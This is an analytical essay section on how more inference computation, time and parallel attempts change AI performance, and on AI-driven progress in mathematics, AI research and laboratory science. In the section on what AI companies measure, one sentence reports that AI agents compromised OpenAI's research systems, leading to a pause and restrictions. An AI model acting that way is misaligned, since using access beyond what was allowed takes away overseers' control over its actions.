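When *q* is 10 percent, ten attempts raise the chance of success to 65 percent. When *q* is 0.1 percent, ten attempts raise it only to 1 percent, and reaching 63 percent takes 1,000. More attempts don't help if the model can't solve the problem at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the resulting pattern, in which extra computation helps models of intermediate strength most, because weak models mostly repeat their failures and strong ones have little left to gain.

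The formula doesn't fit a model that continues a single attempt. As *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) points out, an unfinished attempt may already contain the right strategy and need only more time to become a full proof. If a proof takes three hours to write out, a model could finish it in one ten-hour attempt but not in ten separate one-hour attempts.

### What a tenfold increase buys

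In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how more computation affected the performance of six models from 2025 and early 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. They measured computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million increased the share of problems solved by 11.7 percentage points, to about 63 percent.

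Ten times the computation thus removed roughly a quarter of the failures. Chess grandmasters improved by a similar amount, making 27 percent fewer blunders when they had about six times as long to think. But the test used only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, nearly doubling an already large limit raised the score by just 0.3 points.

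Newer models have gained more on longer projects. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making a database faster, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting design, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. They also ran six of the models with shorter limits. The time limit quadruples from each column of the table to the next.

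| Model | 1/64 of the time | 1/16 | 1/4 | Full time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.9 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.1 | 21.1 | 32.3 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9 | 17.7 | 32.1 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.7 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 11.8 |

Interpolating between the measured limits, we estimate that having all of the time instead of a tenth of it added about 19 points for Astra and 35 for Fable 5.2. More time also helped in *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents write training material for other models. One agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had 180 minutes instead of 45.

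These results contradict the strong reading of "no direct connection", unless such programs create no knowledge, as Fallibilist holds about chess programs. That claim is harder to defend when an agent proposes an aircraft design, tests it in practice flights and revises it after finding a fault.

Time limits are an imperfect measure of computation, though. In longer runs, the two Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold increase in thinking speed alone would make such a run only 1.8 times as fast. Running the commands on faster computers would also shorten the wait.

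A longer deadline can also help by changing how a model plans its work. Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four, even though most of the runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour.

### Recognising a correct answer

Making many attempts helps little if no one can tell which is right. Suppose one attempt in ten is correct. Ten attempts will include at least one correct answer 65 percent of the time, but picking one at random still succeeds only 10 percent of the time. Choosing the most common answer does even worse if the model gives the same wrong answer in three attempts out of ten, because that answer becomes more likely to win as the number of attempts grows.

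McFadyen and colleagues tested the benefit of splitting a budget among ten attempts. The share of problems solved rose from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, but only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent on FrontierMath. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so both results depend on a perfect way to pick out correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25 points when the researchers told models whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they didn't.

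In engineering, a designer can test a solution on examples but doesn't know every condition it will meet. Cole and colleagues reproduced this by letting agents practise on some cases and scoring them on others. Averaged over 14 models and 21 tasks, a random attempt scored 26, the attempt with the best practice score got 32, and the best of eight scored 38. Choosing by practice score therefore achieved about half of the possible gain over a random attempt.

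How well practice scores worked for choosing among attempts depended on the task. When agents had to train a small model to solve chess puzzles, choosing by practice score gave an attempt almost as good as the best one. On software tasks, it captured only a third of the possible gain, and one attempt in seven passed every practice check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

More checking didn't solve the problem. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave finished designs to new runs of the same models for another hour, and told half of the runs to test every change before accepting it. The runs told to test left the design unchanged more often but scored no better than the others. The agents' tests resembled the practice cases, so the tests missed the same faults. This supports the critical rationalists' emphasis on criticism, since extra guesses led to better designs only when the tests could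 expose their errors.

The same study compared serial and parallel work directly. Opus 5.5 and Sol did five tasks either in one full-length run or in two half-length runs. For each pair of short runs, the researchers used the one with the better practice score. The long run won by 5.7 points on average, and would still have won by 3.4 points if the researchers had always picked the short run that was actually better. The advantage was 13 points on a task that involved training a language model and close to zero on two others.

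This experiment is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that steps taken in sequence are worth more than the same number taken in parallel. It also counts against Temple's rule that a processor 1,000 times as powerful is as good as 1,000 people, at least for work in which each step builds on earlier ones. But the experiment compared one run with two, so we can infer little from it about a thousandfold difference.

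### People and AI at different budgets

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks in RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark. The agents did better than the experts on small budgets but worse on large ones. METR (2026) reports the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents reproduce research papers.

METR now measures an agent's expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that a further 1 percent cut took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

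Each agent could spend about $10,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have cut it by about 4 percent. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300.

That comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, while the human estimate covers only labour. But METR thinks cheaper experiments wouldn't have changed the result much, since the agents' progress had mostly levelled off.

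METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only certain apples may pick those with very little effort, but it will find few left on a second run. If this is right, the agents lacked the right kind of ideas, and running them faster would only have brought them to the same point sooner.

These agents are now several generations old. OWE-Bench tested much newer ones, and the best were still improving at the longest time limits. The final doubling of the limit added 11 points for Fable 5.2. But OWE-Bench has no human scores, so it can't show whether the crossing point has moved or disappeared.

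In November, METR's staff published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a news report on it, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and found none of the designs useful.

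When AI agents do complete a task, they are typically several times faster than human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes much of this to agents taking fewer actions, because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. So some of their speed comes from what they already know.

### Where extra computation fails

Models often stop making progress long before they run out of computation. In one part of the FrontierMath test, the researchers told models when an answer was wrong and let them try again. About 65 percent of runs ended with a correct answer. Another 30 percent ended because the model kept giving essentially the same wrong answer, and only 5 percent ended because it ran out of tokens. For most of the failures, a larger token budget would not have helped unless it also led the model to try something new. This resembles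 the mental set, or persistence with a familiar approach, that other experiments have found in language models.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar case on a longer project. One agent tried and ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. It had another 110 hours but never changed its approach again. Another agent declared its project complete soon after its automated reviewer had rejected its paper, leaving seven hours that a person would probably have used.

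*Into the Unknown* (2026) studied nine agents working on open problems from 15 scientific papers and found that agents that took longer on the same problem tended to do worse. However, the researchers didn't assign the running times, so the slower agents may have been less capable. An experiment that gave the same agent more time would provide better evidence.

Working longer can make results worse. McFadyen and colleagues cite 2025 research in which longer reasoning lowered models' accuracy, an effect called inverse scaling. In their own tests, models sometimes reached a good answer to a medical question and then replaced it with a worse one. On OWE-Bench's aircraft task, some agents kept working after finding their best design and submitted a worse one. Keeping the best version would prevent this, but only if the agent can recognise which version is best.

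A different kind of limit appeared in a system that builds a network of linked concepts. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Pal and colleagues ran the system for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the network further from its starting point, although the system kept adding concepts and finding links between distant ones.

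Links like these may still be valuable, since inventions such as the electric railway combined things that people already had. But the additional rounds stayed within areas the system had already explored, and DeBardeleben suggests that a fresh starting point or a real experiment may eventually be more useful than another round. These results come from one system, so others might not stop in the same way.

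### Are AI systems confined to human concepts?

The graph system raises the larger question of whether an AI trained on human work can get beyond human concepts. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, discusses the hypothesis that it can't, which the paper calls the abstraction barrier. The hypothesis comes from co-author Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts. In his view, a being with experience of the world first has to turn physical reality into symbols. Current models get concepts such as force from texts by people who have already done this. If Lerchner is right, these models might surpass people only in speed and memory.

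Genewein and colleagues support the hypothesis with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but it was also true of Newton's contemporaries. People took more than two centuries to get from Newton to general relativity, and they needed new measurements and mathematics to do it. A fairer question is whether the model could take the next step, such as inventing calculus, and then build on it. Researchers could test this by training a model only on texts from before a certain date and seeing whether it arrives at a concept introduced soon afterwards.

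The main evidence against the barrier is that programs have made new discoveries. In two systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test scores the results. FunSearch made the largest improvement in 20 years to a bound in the cap set problem, a question about patterns of points. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for that case in 56 years. Large teams of agents have since solved famous open problems.

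These results show that systems trained on human work can find new answers. They are weaker evidence that such systems can form new concepts, because people had already defined the problems and, for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, what counted as a better solution. Defenders of the hypothesis can say that the systems found new results with old concepts, but they could say this about almost any discovery unless they specify in advance what would count as a new concept.

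Even if the barrier is real, hardware could matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues think very large groups of fast AIs might outperform human organisations even if no single AI had new kinds of ideas.

### More computation or a better model

Better training can improve results as much as a large increase in computation. On OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1 with the full time limit, while its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 34.1 with a quarter of that limit. Fable 5.2's working time was about a third of Fable 5.1's, after accounting for how much of its limit each model used. With the full limit, Fable 5.2 scored 25 points more than Fable 5.1 and cost only 20 percent more.

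The difference can be much larger between models from different developers. GPT-6 Astra did about as well in 1/64 of the time limit as GLM-5.3 did in all of it. But equal time doesn't mean equal computation, because some models do far more work on each token. Price is a rough measure of computation. At about $1.40 per attempt, Sol scored 14.7 in 1/32 of the time limit and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 12.4 in the full time. Most of Sol's apparent advantage in this comparison disappears when the price is the same.

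McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models from the same companies at equal token limits. Newer models could solve more problems on all six tests analysed this way, but used significantly fewer tokens per solution on only four. So the main benefit of newer models was solving problems that older ones couldn't, rather than solving the same problems with fewer tokens.

Other measures of AI progress don't separate the two causes as well. The length of tasks the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. The philosopher Toby Ord warns that part of such a trend could come from spending more on computation for each task.

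Better results from a better-trained model don't show that knowledge, rather than hardware, made the difference, because training uses a great deal of computation. Developers train a model once, and every copy benefits. Better training also makes later computation more productive. Between the shortest and longest time limits that Cole and colleagues tested, a 128-fold increase, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each gained about 11 points, while Fable 5.2 gained 52.

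## Research done with AI in mathematics, AI development and the laboratory

Companies and universities now use AI systems on unanswered questions, so the effect of faster and cheaper thinking should show in the rate of discovery. If Yudkowsky's contrast between mathematics and astronomy is right, AI should speed up research most where all the work can be done on a computer. This is true of almost all mathematics. AI development also happens on computers, but its experiments use a lot of expensive computing time. Laboratory researchers have to wait for cells, patients and instruments.

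### Open problems in mathematics

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up" by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

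If all the agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years. But no single chain of reasoning can have lasted more than 88 hours. OpenAI therefore gained a lot from being able to run many agents at once, although nobody outside the company knows how much of their work was useful.

The credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied a central idea and the agents mainly carried it out. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen with no outside force, which Terence Tao (2026) discusses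 in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

DeBardeleben describes 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, after it gave about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. If each family settled one problem, the model succeeded about 9 percent of the time. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that uses extra computation. If the failures took just as long, each family took about 32 hours including failed attempts, which is still very little for an open problem. Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, but the others may contain errors.

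Records for the degree–diameter problem have also changed quickly. The problem asks how many points a network can have if each point connects to at most *d* others and any two points are at most *k* steps apart. With three connections and two steps, the answer is 10: one point, its three neighbours, and two further neighbours for each of those. Mathematicians keep a table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of *d* and *k*. From January to 7 October 2026, they added 192 new records, covering 80 of the combinations. Data on earlier records are incomplete, and DeBardeleben warns that the burst doesn't prove AI was the cause. Faster chips alone are an unlikely explanation, since chips improve gradually.

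The broadest count is in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post that ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December, 32 of the top 100 were solved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. That pace was at least 68 times the average for those 34 years. Chips didn't become 68 times faster in 2026, but AI companies had better models, ran many more copies of them and aimed at famous problems, and the count can't separate these causes. It's also unclear how long the pace will last, because the models may be using up a stock of problems that were already within reach.

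Research that can be done entirely on a computer won't necessarily see a similar jump. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded from public data that the discovery of software security flaws had sped up sharply and mathematics somewhat, but that the discovery of better optimisations had not sped up dramatically. Ordinary academic output had also changed less than the famous results might suggest. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers in a large online archive and found no drop in errors in mathematical theorems since 2022, and no increase in the number of theorems, figures or tables in papers. Both studies came before the autumn's results, so they may understate the change in mathematics.

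### The unit-distance counterexample

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. On a square grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs.

Erdős saw that a finer grid gives more pairs. Suppose five grid steps make one unit. Because 3² + 4² = 5², each point has partners five steps along a row or column, and also three steps along one and four along the other. That makes 12 partners per point, or about 6*n* pairs. If the unit is √1105 steps, each point has 32 partners. The number of partners keeps rising in larger grids, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, a large enough set of points would always have fewer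 than *n*^(1 + ε) pairs.

The model found arrangements that beat this limit. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof and explains its connection with Erdős's grid. A grid point *a* steps across and *b* steps up can stand for the complex number *a* + *bi*. In this number system, 5 has the factors 2 + *i* and 2 − *i*, and different choices among such factors give different steps of the same length. Erdős used more and more primes in this one system, while the model used a fixed set of primes in ever larger number systems. A single ordinary prime can split into more and more factors in these larger systems, so the number of choices grows exponentially. Number theorists had already shown how to build such systems while keeping the points dense enough.

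The improvement was tiny at first. The explicit example in the human version has an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, who co-wrote the remarks, soon raised it to 1.014. The best proven upper limit is still 4/3.

### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom lists four things a mathematician would have needed to find the counterexample: a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, a belief that other number systems were worth exploring, and enough knowledge of a specialised branch of number theory. Suppose that one in ten of those who worked on the problem met each of the last three conditions, independently of the others. Then only one in 1,000 would have met all three, and making the other 999 think faster would have achieved little.

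The shared expectation clearly mattered. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem, and it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. Most of the model's written reasoning was an attempt to build one. The expectation looks a lot like the mental set of chess players who can't stop looking at a familiar checkmate, except that a whole field shared it.

Breadth of knowledge also mattered, because the people who cared about the problem mostly worked in geometry and combinatorics, not number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the right experts had gathered a month earlier to find a counterexample, they would have succeeded in about the time they later spent studying the model's proof. If so, humans could think fast enough to solve the problem. But those experts would have started with the two most useful hints, that the conjecture was false and that number theory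 could show it.

Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests that these hints might not have been enough. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems and failed. He had thought of letting the systems grow without limit, but found this "very scary" because it takes a lot of time and often doesn't work. Sawin adds that the most natural first attempt, replacing Erdős's number system with another single one, is misleading. It only gives Erdős's old result again, so trying a whole sequence seems pointless.

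Speed could still help mathematicians test approaches they expect to fail. Suppose an approach takes six months and has a 2 percent chance of success. A mathematician would spend an average of 25 years on such approaches for each success, and few would consider that a good use of a career. For someone 100 times faster, the average falls to three months. Thinking faster doesn't correct a mistaken expectation that an idea will fail, but it lets mathematicians check the idea in less time.

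Gowers suggests measuring this trade by treating a proof's difficulty as the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints amount to *k* yes-or-no answers, an expert without them could try all 2^*k* possible series. A thinker 1,000 times faster could therefore do without about ten of these answers, since 2^10 is 1,024. A more surprising hint counts as more answers. If experts give a counterexample only one chance in 32, the advice to look for one is worth five yes-or-no answers. Gowers guesses that the unit-distance proof needed rather few hints, and he expects AI to solve harder problems soon.

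It is harder to judge how much success depends on the number of attempts. The model produced the proof in a single attempt, but companies choose which successes to announce. Daniel Litt notes that the best autonomous results have come from running models on entire lists of problems. Even a small success rate then produces many results, and some will be on questions that few suitable experts had paid attention to.

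The case best supports breadth and freedom from the shared expectation as explanations. Patience was probably necessary too, and persisting with a problem takes a fast machine less time. But this is only one case, and it may be unusual. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, divides AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and argues that AI had not yet built a substantial new theory. It dates from August, before most of the year's biggest results. Djbinder's later count doesn't support the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

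People could check the unit-distance proof quickly because it was short, and a computer has since checked nearly all of it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version, which relies on two older theorems whose statements people compared with the original sources. Computer checking gives mathematics a big advantage over other sciences, because once a proof is in Lean, a reader has to confirm only that the theorem and its assumptions are the intended ones, not check every step.

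### What AI companies measure about their own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, describes how much of its AI research the company had handed to agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. It was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since January 2025.

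Neither figure measures progress. Agent workdays count effort, and an agent can spend eight hours on something useless. OpenAI points out that the number of experiments could have risen because it had acquired more computers. Planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks that agents do worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

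After agents compromised its research systems in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and then restricted work on Astra, its most capable family of models. In the week after the restrictions began, the computing capacity assigned to Astra experiments fell by 59 percent, but capacity for other models rose by about 85 percent of the amount lost. This suggests that researchers had plenty of other experiments to run and were short of computers.

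OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent work a day.

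Doubling the agents' success rate doesn't double the pace of research. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks of three hours each. If agents complete 46 and the researcher does the other 54, the researcher's time falls from 300 hours to 162, so the work goes 1.85 times as fast. If the researcher also spends 15 minutes checking each of the agents' 100 attempts, it goes only 1.6 times as fast. Researchers probably also give agents the tasks that agents do best, so the gain across all their work would be smaller still.

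In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that an internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

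A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). This fits poorly with the October report, but both can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may have helped Google keep up a steady rate that would otherwise have fallen. A steady index therefore can't rule out a contribution from AI, though Kavukcuoglu's statement is an opinion, not a measurement of that contribution.

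The best evidence of a real acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

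The estimate is uncertain, though, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. In the published version, Anthropic also left out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A new method can produce a similar jump without research speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models.

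People who read the same evidence disagree sharply about what comes next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound. That depends on whether *r* is above 1 and on how far thinking can replace experiments.

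Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that forecasters rely on benchmarks with clear answers. Benchmark trends implied that the best AI in September would complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. Naam's figures imply that, at the same reliability, agents could complete real work tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The gap may arise partly because researchers sometimes set tasks that nobody could complete. Even so, it suggests that much of AI research still depends on people who notice when the agents have gone wrong.

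### Waiting times in the laboratory

In a laboratory, many steps take a fixed amount of time. Human cells in a dish typically need about a day to divide. If a biologist has 1,000 cells and needs a million, the cells must double ten times, which takes about ten days however quickly the biologist thinks. A good plan can save some of that time. Starting with 32,000 cells would require only five doublings, though someone would have to have grown those cells beforehand.

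Clinical trials need time to recruit patients as well as to see how they respond to treatment. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that trials are often delayed or ended early because volunteers are hard to recruit. AI could make this worse by designing treatments for very specific groups. If a trial needs 400 patients and hospitals can recruit 20 a month, recruitment takes 20 months. If the treatment suits only a tenth of those patients, recruitment takes almost 17 years. However, a well-targeted drug may also work better. If its effect is three times as large, the trial needs only about a ninth as many patients, and recruitment takes 22 months.

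Yudkowsky pointed out that physicists and astronomers mostly wait for time on instruments. An AI could help them choose the most informative test, which might help more than producing theories faster.

Results can slow even as computation improves, as drug development shows. Tomašev and colleagues cite Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug in the United States has roughly doubled every nine years, despite great advances in computer-aided design and automated screening. New drugs have to improve on a growing number of existing ones, and trials have become more expensive to run, so this trend, like the chip industry's falling research productivity, doesn't show that computers contributed little.

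### What automation and simulation can save

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimate that the AI of the time could make biomedical research about twice as fast. They think future systems might make mental tasks up to 100 times as fast and physical tasks up to 25 times. A project whose time was split evenly between the two would then go 40 times as fast. If a tenth of the original time were biological waiting that nobody could shorten, and the rest were still evenly split, the project would go only about eight times as fast.

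Automation and faster methods save time in physical experiments in different ways. In one automated chemistry laboratory, robots handled 16 samples in parallel and did 688 experiments in eight days. At half a day each, one person would have needed 344 days. Another laboratory made a single step faster, cutting the heating time for new materials from between two and six hours to ten minutes. The gain was smaller when a robotic system made a set of 20 compounds, which took 72 hours instead of 120. Shipping delays took up part of a six-month protein engineering project. Its developers thought better planning could shorten the project to two months, and continuous operation could shorten it to one or two weeks.

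Many of these figures come from the people who built the systems, and they mostly cover single steps in favourable cases. Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments but found large gains in writing and publishing papers more plausible. All eight thought the time scientists take to adopt new tools would be an important bottleneck.

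Simulations can save laboratory time by ruling out bad ideas. Suppose one candidate drug in 1,000 works. Without a simulation, chemists must test about 1,000 candidates for each success. If they test only candidates that pass a simulation, and it accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones, they need about 57 tests per success. Running the same simulation on a faster computer would supply candidates sooner, but the chemists would still need about 57 tests per success. A simulation that accepted half as many bad candidates would reduce this to about 29.

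Extra computation can sometimes make a simulation more accurate, as it has for weather forecasts, but in other cases scientists lack the measurements to correct the simulation's errors. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, gives the example of BindCraft, a system for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. When its developers used AlphaFold 3 to screen designs, a substantial share of those it accepted failed in the laboratory. Optimising designs harder against such a program can even make them worse, because they may exploit its mistakes.

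Better use of old data can avoid some waiting. Ding describes how researchers used machine learning to search about 22,000 old measurements of chemical mixtures for overlooked reactions, then confirmed some by experiment. In another project, researchers trained a model on records of both failed and successful attempts to make crystals. The conditions it recommended worked 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for conditions chosen by people. These cases weaken Kelly's claim that the necessary data don't exist yet. But old records often can't show what causes what. Patients who took a drug may have recovered more often because they were healthier to begin with, and doctors may need a trial to find out.

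### Four scarcities

DeBardeleben asks what would limit science if machines did nearly all its mental work better and more cheaply than people. He expects four things to remain scarce:

- **Selection:** deciding which questions and proposals deserve further work.
- **Physical access:** getting the experiments, measurements and observations that a proposal needs.
- **Validation:** establishing which claims the evidence supports, and how strongly.
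- **Institutional choice:** deciding whether to act on a claim, fund more work or accept a risk, and who will answer for the outcome.

He illustrates them with an imagined search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce these to 40. The programme's managers choose six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to test two. If the agents were ten times faster, they would propose 100,000 compositions, but there would still be time to test only two.

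DeBardeleben accepts the objection that AI should also reduce the effort of choosing and checking, since both require thought. But he argues that a limit remains wherever a task needs something reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made, or the authority and public legitimacy that only an institution can provide.

This argument is convincing for physical access, but it also shortens the list of limits. If AI becomes good at choosing and checking, much of the remaining difficulty in selection and validation will be a shortage of measurements. Mathematics shows how far this can go, since a computer can check a finished proof. Institutional limits also differ from physical ones, such as the time a cell takes to divide, because institutions can change their rules, delegate more decisions to machines or accept more risk. They may have good reasons not to, since an AI agent can't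 be held responsible for a bad experiment in the way a person can. But they would then be choosing to go slower, and competitors might choose differently.

Selection could also remain difficult because, as DeBardeleben warns, every project in a programme may look sensible while all of them depend on the same mistaken assumption. He recommends reserving some laboratory capacity for experiments that could prove the assumption wrong, since even different models may share a mistake if they learned from the same data.

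### Wider impact, narrower topics

AI already affects what scientists choose to study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent smaller, and papers that built on the same AI-assisted work engaged with one another about 22 percent less.

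As with supercomputers, comparing users with non-users probably exaggerates the benefit. The narrowing is modest, and most of the papers date from before AI agents could do research. One likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who want to use it move towards questions that already have good data. Brand found a similar change in papers about AI, whose titles and abstracts have become more alike since November 2022.

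If AI draws researchers towards the same well-measured questions, faster tools could produce more results on those questions while other subjects fall further behind. In the unit-distance case, by contrast, a model applied number theory to a problem that few number theorists had considered. The difference may lie in how people chose the question. A scientist looking for a use for AI has a reason to pick a subject with plenty of data, whereas a company that gives a model thousands of open problems covers many subjects, including some that are out of fashion. Even then, the model works only on questions that somebody has already asked.
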